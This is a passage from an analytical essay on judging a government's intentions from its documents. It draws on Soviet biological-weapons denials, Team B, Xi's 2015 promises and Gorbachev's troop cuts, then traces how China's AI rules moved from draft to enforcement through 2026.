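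Wong's method needs frequent events, and major decisions on AI safety are rare. He had 2,557 days to work with, while China might make three such decisions in a year. Suppose a program predicts them correctly 70 percent of the time, where coin tosses would get half right. Researchers would need about 37 decisions to have an 80 percent chance of showing, at the usual standard of statistical significance, that the program does better than chance. At three a year, that would take more than twelve years, and by then both the technology and the leadership will probably have changed.

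The method behind the Hong Kong index transfers even less well, because it needs a precedent. No government has shut down a leading AI model because it was slipping out of human control, so there is no earlier coverage to compare with today's. A program trained on another episode, such as Beijing's campaign against its internet companies in 2020 and 2021, would still return an answer whether or not the comparison was sound, just as the Hong Kong index kept returning dates in 1989.

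Programs are already useful for finding changes that a person can then check, and this doesn't require them to predict anything. A program can show when a ministry first used the phrase "loss of control", which documents copied the wording, which draft dropped it, and which speeches only repeat an approved line.

Researchers who want to test predictions could choose smaller events than major AI laws, which are rare. Committees regularly publish draft standards, invite comments and issue final versions. A program or a specialist could forecast whether a testing requirement will remain in the final text, or whether a standard will appear by its deadline. Within a few years, there would be enough results to score these forecasts. The scores would measure how well the forecaster understands the Chinese bureaucracy, which is easier to learn than what Xi would do in an emergency.

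## Cases in which documents misled their readers

An analyst who used software to process every official Soviet statement on biological weapons between 1972 and 1991 would have concluded that Moscow supported the ban on them and obeyed it, but the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons program in the world. A large archive doesn't protect an analyst from false statements, and it helps only a little when the statements are honest but the analyst has already decided what they mean.

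### The germ weapons treaty

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons worldwide. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) recounts that the Soviet Union initially opposed the treaty but dropped its opposition in 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then settled the final wording between themselves, removing the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972.

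A few months earlier, the Soviet Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of its own program, which grew to 40 or 50 facilities. Many of them were under Biopreparat, an organization that officials passed off as civilian. Within a year of an order, the program's reserve factories could together have begun making thousands of tons of germ weapons.

Part of the reason was money for science. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted the Soviet Union to catch up in genetic engineering. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

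Soviet distrust of Nixon also played a part. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American biological weapons buildings that Washington was converting into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet weapons scientists later told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that KGB briefers had assured them the American weapons program was continuing.

Soviet readers had American documents to support that belief. In 1970 a US Army journal ran "Ethnic Weapons", an article on germs that might harm some races and spare others. Such an article in Moscow would almost always have had official approval, but this one was just a doctor's piece that an editor had accepted. Zilinskas assumes that the general in charge of the Soviet program saw it and concluded that it was officially approved, though he has no record of that. Until 1971, the FBI and the US Army made matters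 worse by using a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the American program was secretly continuing. Leitenberg, who later interviewed former Soviet officials, doubts that this deception changed Moscow's decision.

### Tainted meat

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the American reaction. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and in March 1980 the TASS news agency published "A Germ of Lying", which accused Washington of trying to stir up the arms race. The CIA had heard rumors of an accident in autumn 1979 but thought the evidence too thin. It then reexamined old satellite images and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound. Soldiers, not doctors, had handled most of the response. The agency came to regard the case for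 a weapons accident as circumstantial but compelling.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against germ weapons, examined the evidence at the CIA's request and was not convinced. He distrusted the agency's second-hand sources, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Soviet scientists brought autopsy data to the United States, and Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible". The next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

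He was wrong, but he had good reason to be wary of American accusations. The CIA's *Soviet Approach to CW/BW Arms Control* (1982) correctly contrasted what Moscow advocated in public with what it did in private. The report also called Soviet involvement in toxin attacks in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan "incontrovertible". Investigators, including Meselson, later found the best-known of those charges, about a poison called "yellow rain", to be unsubstantiated.

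In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reproduces internal memos from the following months. In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry circulated a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defense minister objected that this would contradict all of Moscow's previous statements on the subject. A day later a deputy foreign minister withdrew the passage as "unfortunate ambiguous wording". An outsider who had seen both drafts would have learned more from the deleted passage than from eighteen years of published denials.

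The American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990. In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, gave his answer to the US Secretary of State, James Baker. His talking points, in the Meselson Archive's *Biological weapons*, include the sentence "We have no biological weapons." They also include offers that look like costly signals: Moscow would consider criminal penalties for anyone who broke the convention, and Americans could visit any facility they had named and send scientists to work there.

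A government can easily offer access because the offer exposes little until the visitors arrive. British and American experts who visited Soviet biological facilities in January 1991 left more suspicious than before. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 anthrax outbreak, admitted the biological weapons program's existence in 1992 as Russia's president. Matthew Meselson visited the city that year and again in 1993, mapped where the victims had been, and found nearly all of them in a narrow band downwind of the military compound. Maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter there. Russian officials have since gone back to saying that the program was purely defensive.

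Moscow's resistance to inspection and its refusal to let investigators into Sverdlovsk were visible all along, but they were weak evidence that it was violating the 1972 treaty. The Soviet Union closed many places to foreigners and resisted inspection in most negotiations, so it would probably have behaved much the same with nothing to hide. Washington had also agreed to leave inspections out of the treaty. The soldiers and decontamination trucks were better evidence, though an accident in a permitted defensive program could also explain their presence.

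Other signs are obvious only in hindsight. Moscow's reversal on the treaty in 1971 looks sinister now because the Central Committee expanded the program the same year. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals published an article accusing the Pentagon of research on "genetic weapons". Zilinskas reads this as a sign of what the Soviet military itself was worried about. An analyst using Alexander George's method of reasoning backward from propaganda to policy might have had the same idea. But Moscow had been making false accusations of germ warfare since 1949, so nobody had much reason to single out this one.

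### Team B and the Soviet generals

Soviet writing on nuclear war posed a different problem, because much of it was sincere. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let a group of outside experts led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, write a competing assessment of Soviet aims. In the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), the group, known as Team B, accused the agency's analysts of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival thinks the way you do. Most American strategists believed that nobody could win a nuclear war, while Soviet military writers discussed how to win one. Team B thought Americans should take those writers at their word.

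Some officials shared that view. An intelligence text from the period, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, describes a Soviet drive for enough superiority to "wage, survive as a national entity, and win" a nuclear or conventional war.

John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull compared American interpretations like these with the memories of former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons officials in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a two-volume study they finished for the Pentagon in 1995. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published it with a summary, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. According to the interviews, a Soviet defense ministry study found in 1968 that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. At an exercise in 1972, officers told Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that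 an American attack would kill 80 million of his citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. When they asked him to push a button, he trembled and asked whether this was definitely an exercise. No one in the leadership believed the official ideology that the country could survive and win a nuclear war.

Team B was right that Soviet leaders wanted more missiles than the Americans had. But according to Soviet officers, the leaders wanted them because they thought the United States was preparing a first strike and would never stop trying to stay ahead. The officers also blamed the arms industry, which they said delivered more weapons than the military had asked for and resisted cuts that would put people out of work. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not persuaded by the claim about industry. If the officers were right, the missile count misled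 the Americans even though it was hard to fake, because they took it as evidence of a military plan when some of the missiles were built because factories wanted to keep their orders.

American analysts also underestimated a Soviet threat. They came to think Moscow was unlikely to launch a preemptive strike, meaning one against an enemy it believed was about to attack. The interviews suggest that Soviet planners kept that option open until 1980. In a severe crisis, an American president who relied on his analysts might have provoked the attack he was trying to prevent.

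Soviet readers made an error much like Team B's. Their satellite photographs showed American missile silos close together with thin covers, so the missiles would probably not survive an attack. The Soviet high command concluded that Washington meant to fire them first. This conclusion had some basis, since American war plans did include a preemptive option.

### What Team B could have noticed

Nobody in Washington in 1976 could have known about Brezhnev's trembling, but Team B could have asked whether a government that dreaded nuclear war would have published anything different. An army has to write about how to win, whatever its political leaders privately think of the chances. *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, a defense of the exercise published ten years later, contains an American example. When Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was asked about winning a nuclear war, he replied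 that anyone in his job who did not prepare to prevail deserved to be impeached. A Soviet Team B could have based a frightening report on that answer. A government that dreads nuclear war is nearly as likely to publish a doctrine of victory as one that does not, so the doctrine's likelihood ratio, in Bayes' rule, is not far above 1.

The Senate Intelligence Committee complained at the time that Team B's members represented only one segment of opinion and spent much of their effort attacking old estimates. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still praises Team B for exposing mirror-imaging, the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Analysts do need that warning, but it didn't tell Team B how Soviet leaders actually thought. Team B inferred that from the most literal reading of the texts.

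The interviews have weaknesses as well. Retired officers on the losing side had reasons to present themselves as peaceful, and they sometimes contradicted each other. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviet Union had dropped plans for a system that would launch missiles automatically after an attack, while several others said it had deployed one. Zilinskas noticed that neither volume contains the word "biology" or "biological". The omission doesn't prove that anyone lied, because most of the interviews were about nuclear forces and few officers had clearance to know about germ weapons. Still, the interviews are the best source on what Soviet leaders feared, and they don't cover germ weapons, the program those leaders most wanted to hide.

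In the preface to *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, his doctoral version of the study, Hines (1995) recalls that the more he learned about the Soviet Union as a government analyst, the less sure he became that he understood its leaders. His colleagues in Washington had few such doubts. Much of their evidence was ambiguous, but hawks and doves both attacked anyone who pointed that out more fiercely than they attacked each other.

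In the early 1980s Hines tried to correct the belief that Soviet generals would use nuclear weapons almost casually. He stressed how hard the generals were working on ways to fight in Europe without nuclear weapons. Some officials took him to mean that Moscow was preparing to start a conventional war, which he did not believe. He learned of the misreading only when he saw people using his arguments to portray Soviet leaders as reckless warmongers.

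### Two promises at the White House

On September 25, 2015, at a press conference with President Obama, Xi Jinping made two commitments that people still argue about. The first was about the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where China had turned seven reefs into artificial islands. Xinhua's *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015), which uses the Chinese name for the Spratlys, quotes Xi as saying that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" there. The second was about hacking. The American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), records Obama's announcement that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage.

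In December 2016 the think tank CSIS published satellite images showing anti-aircraft guns on all seven islands. By May 2018 American officials were saying China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of them, and the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise. The United States says Xi broke his word. China replies that it may defend its own territory, that limited defenses are not militarization, and that American warships are the ones militarizing the area.

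Neither president had defined "militarization", and Xi had described only China's intentions at the time, without promising future restraint. Still, missile batteries are militarization by any ordinary meaning of the word, and most people who heard Xi would have taken him to be ruling them out.

A reader who had kept track of the earlier evidence would have been less surprised. In April 2015 China's foreign ministry had said that the islands would serve military defense as well as fishing, rescue and weather forecasting. By September one of them had a runway about three kilometers long, far longer than weather forecasting required. The statement and the runway together made it likely that Beijing would not count "defensive" weapons as militarization, though nobody could tell from them how far it would go in arming the islands.

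The promise on hacking was much more precise. It covered theft for commercial purposes and left both countries free to spy for national security. In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported a steep fall in intrusions by groups based in China, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Xi's reorganization of the military or the American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014 may have contributed more to the fall than the promise did. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the drop may be due to hackers becoming more careful.

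In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials called this a breach of the 2015 commitment, and Beijing denied the accusation. Even when investigators can identify the hackers, they have to show what the theft was for to prove a breach. A jet engine design is useful to both an air force and an airliner manufacturer, so China could steal it for military use, which the commitment allowed, and then use it for commercial gain, which was forbidden.

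Two promises are too few to show that precise promises work better than vague ones, even though intrusions fell for a time while China armed the islands. American officials had also been preparing sanctions over cyber theft before Xi arrived, which gave him a separate reason to rein in the hackers. Precise wording did at least mean that the two governments later argued about evidence, whereas on the Spratlys they agree about most of what is there and disagree about what to call it. A promise to keep AI "under human control", with no definition, would lead to the same kind of disagreement over terms.

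### Leaders and their intelligence agencies

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) and the book that followed, *Knowing the Adversary*, argue that leaders and intelligence agencies trust different evidence. Yarhi-Milo used some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how Britain saw Nazi Germany before the Second World War, how the Carter administration saw Moscow as relations collapsed in the late 1970s, and how the Reagan administration saw it as the Cold War ended.

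Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers judge a rival's intentions. They might look at its costly actions, at its military capabilities, or, in her own explanation, selective attention, at whatever their personal and organizational biases lead them to notice. She found strong support in the records for selective attention and mixed support for the other two. Intelligence agencies repeatedly focused on weapons and forces, which they are set up to count. Leaders relied heavily on vivid personal experience, especially meetings, and she notes that they sometimes ignored costly signals.

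Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came home believing Hitler would keep his word, while British intelligence was tracking German rearmament. Jimmy Carter said the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had changed his view of Moscow's goals more than anything else since he took office. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had long distrusted those goals, but his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, had seen much the same events and stayed more hopeful. Ronald Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev four times between 1985 and the summer of 1988. At the last meeting, in Moscow, he said his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era, although American intelligence was still stressing Soviet weapons programs.

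These cases don't show that personal impressions are worse than files. Reagan trusted his own impressions and saw the change in Moscow sooner than many of his experts, although Chamberlain had been disastrously wrong to trust his. Three periods are also too few to show how often either kind of reader is right, and a leader's diary may not record everything that persuaded him.

Leaders often set aside their own experts' evaluations, Yarhi-Milo told Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. A president may give more weight to the memory of a dinner with Xi than to a careful paper on the wording of a Chinese draft rule. Reader bias is one of the few problems in this field that people can look for in advance. Before a summit, an analyst or adviser can check for it by writing down what evidence would lower their estimate of the other side. If they can't think of any, their estimate probably no longer depends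 on what they read.

### Slow to believe Gorbachev

American readers made the opposite mistake after Gorbachev took power in 1985, dismissing a sincere statement. In May 1987 the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, announced a doctrine of never starting a war. Soviet spokesmen had always called their doctrine defensive, so the announcement was weak evidence by itself.

On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without asking for anything in return. In *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, he also promised to withdraw six tank divisions, assault troops and river-crossing units from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

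Skeptics had reasonable arguments. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* put Soviet military strength at 5,096,000, which made the cut about 10 percent. It pointed to a shrinking pool of recruits and a weak economy, either of which could have forced Gorbachev to make a cut even if his aims had not changed. It recommended allowing for both a genuine accommodation and a scheme to divide the Western alliance. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*, some officials in the new Bush administration suspected a scheme. Even after the cuts, Soviet conventional forces in Europe would outnumber NATO's.

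The total number of troops to be cut was the least informative part of the speech. A government short of recruits and money would want to reduce its army, but it could have made the cuts anywhere. The speech announced cuts to tank divisions in East Germany and troops trained to cross rivers, the forces a surprise attack on Western Europe would have needed first. A leader planning to keep that option would have cut something else. Anyone could have seen this on the day of the speech. Moscow had also accepted American inspectors at its missile bases under a 1987 treaty, and by February 1989 its army had left Afghanistan.

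Some readers had reasons not to welcome signs that the Soviet threat was fading. The National Security Archive (2018) published cables in which senior Italian officials complained to an American envoy that this would make it harder to keep up defense spending. As president-elect, Bush told Gorbachev he would need a little time to review the issues. The National Security Archive (2008) thinks the two sides lost at least a year of arms reductions because of the delay. That is a guess about what would have happened without the delay, although Soviet records show that Gorbachev was ready to move quickly.

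In October 1989 American intelligence officers compared Gorbachev's promises with what his army was doing. They noted in a memo that he was under no formal obligation and could change course at any time, but had a strong interest in showing that he was keeping his word. According to a further estimate from April 1990, the cuts had fundamentally weakened Soviet forces. By then sixteen months had passed since the speech in which he promised the cuts, and the Berlin Wall had already come down. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media has published both documents.

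Readers who decided that Gorbachev's government was honest would also have been wrong. In August 1990, while Soviet divisions were going home, Shevardnadze told Baker that Moscow had no biological weapons. Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents prove Gorbachev knew about the program and repeatedly denied it. Hoffman finds his role unclear before May 15, 1990, when a Politburo colleague sent him a memo that itself misrepresented the program. Whatever Gorbachev knew, his government kept its word on tanks while lying about biological weapons. Analysts needed to judge its honesty separately for each kind of weapon.

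The two cases also differed in what outsiders could check. The United States could use satellites to count tanks leaving East Germany, but not to see what was growing in a Biopreparat laboratory. Satellite images of a data center reveal about as little about the AI model being trained inside.

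## How Chinese AI rules moved from draft to enforcement

Outsiders can learn about a government's priorities from the details of its regulations. A Chinese leader can promise both safety and rapid growth in a speech, but officials writing a rule have to choose between them where they conflict, because they must decide which companies it covers, what those companies must do and what happens if they don't. If officials publish a draft first, readers can compare it with the final text to see which duties they kept after hearing objections.

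### From proposal to penalty

A Chinese AI rule can pass through six stages, though some rules skip one and the order varies.

| Stage | Who acts | Does it bind companies? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert proposal | Scholars and research institutes | No | Model AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences |
| Legislative plan | State Council or legislature | No, it directs officials' work | Listings of an AI law since 2023 |
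| Draft for comment | Usually one or more ministries | Normally not | Generative AI draft, April 2023 |
| Final measure | Ministries | Yes | Generative AI measures, July 2023 |
| Technical standard | Standards committee | Officially often not, in practice often yes | Standards for labeling AI content |
| Enforcement | Regulators | Yes | Compulsory filings, orders to suspend a service |

In papers for the Carnegie Endowment in 2023 and 2024, Sheehan traced China's early rules on recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic media such as deepfakes (2022) and generative AI (2023) back through these stages. He found that academics, mid-level bureaucrats, journalists and policy staff at technology companies had done much to shape them. According to the 2024 paper, the first two sets of rules began with the Party's long-standing worry about what people post and read online.

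Sheehan calls this process a "policy funnel" and hoped it could be used to project future rules. It is a good guide to whose articles are worth reading. But he traced existing rules back to the proposals behind them, while a forecaster has to judge which current proposals will become rules. For that, someone would need to count the expert proposals that looked just as promising but never became rules.

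### The generative AI rules of 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on April 11, 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. It took comments until May 10. Seven agencies issued the final measures in July, and the measures took effect on August 15. Both texts are available in English, the first as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and the second as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

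| Subject | April draft | July final |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI products, and serving the public | Services to the public; research and internal use are exempt |
| Political content | Output must reflect "Socialist Core Values" | The same, and users must comply too |
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve accuracy |
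| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people |
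| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |
| Penalties beyond those in existing laws | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension |

In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng describe the changes on accuracy and data as a shift from responsibility for results to responsibility for effort. The original duties were nearly impossible to meet because no developer can vouch for everything in a training set drawn from the internet. Any competent government would have had to relax them, so this part of the softening is weak evidence about Beijing's priorities.

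The dropped profiling ban is more informative, because companies could have obeyed it. The removal of the fines matters less than it seems to. The largest fine was roughly $14,000, which is trivial for a company like Baidu, and the regulator kept the power to suspend a service, which would hurt such a company far more.

The dramatic change in scope in the English versions may be partly an effect of translation. The Chinese sentence in the April draft can also be read as covering only those who develop or use generative AI *in order to* serve the public. On that reading, the exemption for research and internal use made an existing limit explicit. Sun and Zeng likewise treat it partly as a clarification, since companies had asked what "the public" meant.

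Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and other companies had made their views known, as had research institutes linked to the industry ministry, and they fairly clearly wanted the softer text. The planning agency and the science and industry ministries then joined the internet regulator in issuing the measures, which gained articles encouraging shared computing resources, domestic chips and "tolerant and cautious" supervision. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) presented the result as an admission that China had to compete for leadership in AI.

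Officials made no such concessions on politics. The July text still required "Core Socialist Values", and its list of forbidden content now included harm to "the nation's image". Services that could influence public opinion still needed a security assessment and had to file their algorithms. When control conflicted with growth, officials relaxed the rules on accuracy, privacy and fines but kept those on political content. A reader could not have learned this order of priorities from any 2023 speech about balancing "development and security".

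The comparison can't show how officials would weigh growth against a dangerous capability, because neither text contained a duty about weapons or loss of control. The closest provision was a clause in the April draft that required providers to cut off users who wrote malicious software. The clause listed malicious software alongside spam and online hype. The July text replaced the list with a general reference to illegal activities.

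By September 4, less than three weeks after the final measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and won approval to serve the public. An analyst who had treated the April draft as a settled plan would have wrongly expected China to hold back its chatbots until they stopped making mistakes.

### The comprehensive law

The State Council planned to send a draft AI law to the legislature in 2023 and again in 2024, but did not send it in either year. An analyst who trusted the plans and gave submission an 80 percent chance each year would have a Brier score of 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent.

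China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but did not publish an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. In July 2026, the state-run portal China.com.cn carried a headline about speeding up legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. On November 4, a day after a press conference at the planning agency, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that China still had no dedicated national AI law but would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" one.

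Beijing has repeated its plan for the law both in years when the law was advancing and in years when it was not, so another mention has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's estimate. A published draft with an article on who enforces it would be stronger evidence.

Expert drafts have also been an unreliable guide to timing. In 2023, Sun and Zeng called the model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences a "likely precursor" to a comprehensive law. The academy released a second version in March 2024, which Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe as favoring light-handed regulation. More than three years after the first version, the government has not published its own draft. The expert drafts are still useful for learning which options Chinese specialists take seriously.

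Beijing is willing to regulate AI. The internet regulator went from draft rules on generative AI to a final text in three months. Narrow measures may give the leadership most of what it wants without a long argument among ministries over who is in charge of AI as a whole.

The delay leaves open whether a comprehensive law would cover models that a company has built but not released. The 2023 measures exempt them, but Sun and Zeng read the academy's model law as not limited to services for the public. Anyone worried about loss of control would learn more from the government's decision on this point than from the date the law passes.

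### New rules in 2026

The revised Cybersecurity Law has a new article on AI, Article 20, which requires the state to support innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. It puts AI oversight in a statute, which outranks a ministry's measures, but Legal 500 notes that it sets no detailed duties for companies. A regulator could cite it as the basis for either a strict testing rule or a subsidy program.

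The more specific texts came from ministries. On April 3, 2026, the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI research and development, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The measures build on an earlier system in which institutions are mainly responsible for reviewing their own work. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* describes further steps taken in July on AI ethics, agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), and "anthropomorphic" AI, such as companion chatbots. Zhao sees a shift from broad principles toward detailed rules based on risk.

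Some large platforms responded to the rules by suspending their human-like role-play features for review, according to the privacy association IAPP. Platforms lose users when they switch off a popular feature, so the suspensions are good evidence that companies expected the rules to have consequences. The rules concerned the harm a chatbot might do to its users.

At the end of July, the internet regulator released a draft law against cyberbullying. Conventus Law points out that the draft would also require online services to monitor AI-generated content and cooperate with the government, duties that go well beyond bullying. Readers who search only for texts with "artificial intelligence" in the title would miss this draft.

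### The export controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers 23 technologies in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries invited comments on the draft until November 15, but required exporters to register any transfer of the listed technologies from the day it was published.

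Under one of the AI items, the ministries want to ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and to require a license for AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. In published answers to reporters, a commerce ministry spokesman warned of the harm if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained such technology, and said one aim was to keep AI under human control. Officials had used that phrase in speeches for years, but now a ministry was using it to justify a specific restriction on companies.

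However, the proposed rule only restricts sending the technology abroad. A Chinese company could build an AI system that writes malicious code and use it in China without breaking the rule.

Other parts of the draft fit a different motive, protecting China's technological lead. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, listed some of the thresholds in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*: computation above 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and performance among the ten best in the world. A ranking is an odd way to measure danger, because a model that can help attack a power grid is still dangerous after ten better ones appear. The commerce ministry also plans to drop technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. The same list covers solar cells, which have nothing to do with AI safety, although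 the ministry cited their use in defense and space.

In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese trade professor Cui Fan openly described a commercial motive, saying that updating the list could stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technology. Concerns about misuse and competitors can both be real, and the draft serves both. An analyst could judge which matters more by checking which items remain in the final list. If it kept the model rankings but dropped the item on malicious code, the safety rationale would look weak.

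The ministries' October draft has large exceptions. It doesn't cover technology that is already public, and new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licenses. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) noted reports in July that regulators were discussing whether to restrict overseas access to the most advanced models, but the draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

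Either the July reports overstated the plan or companies talked officials out of it. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the AI entries had changed since a first version some months earlier, and that the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns. The change resembles the softening of 2023, but it happened before publication, so outsiders can't compare the versions. If the bargaining has moved to this earlier stage, analysts who measure industry influence by comparing published drafts with final texts will underestimate it.

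On the same day, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting on spreading AI through the economy. The passage on AI in Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) is mostly about algorithms, electricity, data and industrial uses, and ends with one sentence on development, security and risk assessment. Catherine Thorbecke, writing a week later in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thought Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the flow of open models, but was not doing so. Her reading fits both the exceptions and the premier's meeting.

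### How the forecasts did

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China discussed the export talks in July. The table below compares her forecast and others about Chinese regulation with the government's own plans.

| Date | Who | Forecast or plan | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | State Council | Submit a draft AI law that year | Wrong |
| 2024 | State Council | Submit a draft AI law that year | Wrong |
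| 2023 | Sun and Zeng | The academy's model law is a likely precursor to a comprehensive AI law | No official draft |
| 2023 | Sun and Zeng | Later rules may not be limited to services for the public | Right: the export draft covers other transfers of technology |
| October 2025 | Sheehan and Singer | Content control is unlikely to lose its leading place | Mostly right so far |
| October 2025 | Sheehan and Singer | The new safety framework could preview standards and possibly regulations | Partly right: rules on human-like AI followed |
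| July 2026 | Schaefer, Trivium China | Talks with companies could change how they release model weights | Partly right: registration began, with easy terms for open models |

The government itself issued the two plans with a deadline and a definite outcome, and both turned out wrong. Most of the analysts' correct forecasts used "may" or "could", which makes them hard to prove wrong. For that reason, and because the table includes only a small sample of the analysts' published judgments, it can't be used to calculate a reliable success rate.

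Sheehan and Singer's second forecast is the most useful of them despite its cautious wording. They were reading the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warned that people might become emotionally dependent on human-like AI. Binding measures on the subject followed within a year. The framework also warned about loss of control, but no comparable rule has followed so far. Since the same document can be a better guide to future rules on some subjects than on others, a forecast should specify which clause will become binding and by what date.

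Arcesati expected China to put considerable effort into shaping large AI models and standards in developing countries (Arcesati and Creemers). The commerce ministry's promise of easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, is consistent with this. But she didn't say how much effort would count as "considerable", and China was already courting those countries when she wrote.

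### What regulators have enforced

China imposes two groups of duties on AI companies. Most concern what a model tells people and how that affects social order. These cover political content, labels on synthetic media, emotional dependence and online abuse. A few concern what a model could help someone do, such as write malicious code or make a weapon. A government can enforce the first group strictly while neglecting the second.

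There is plenty of evidence that China enforces its content rules. Companies have to file their services and pass security assessments before launch, and eleven had reportedly done so within weeks in 2023. Platforms have withdrawn role-play features. Sheehan and Singer report that some standards for labeling AI-generated content are final and in effect. Sun and Zeng describe how, even before the 2023 measures, officials had acted against platforms in China that offered access to foreign AI services.

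These examples mostly show companies complying before regulators penalized them. Analysts don't see the models that developers never filed, or the changes a developer made after a private call from the regulator. Counting published penalties would therefore understate how strict the system is. On the other hand, a filing shows only that a company satisfied the regulator at the time, not that the model kept behaving acceptably after an update.

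The record on dangerous capabilities is very limited, and export registration is the best example. On October 22, six days after the notice, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had registered, released models openly and licensed them for use abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) explains that people outside China could already use DeepSeek's models, so the registrations concerned the transfer of the underlying technology.

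Registration under the notice records the details of an export and doesn't test the technology for safety. Exporters give the names of the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. They judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Two quick registrations show that the ministry has a working system and that well-known companies use it, but not that anyone examined the models for dangerous abilities or that the ministry would have stopped a release if someone had found one.

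The ethics reviews introduced in April could in principle catch a dangerous project before a company has anything to export. But an institution that reviews its own work has an interest in approving it. Published refusals, or reports of projects that a review committee changed, would be much better evidence of effective review than the number of committees.

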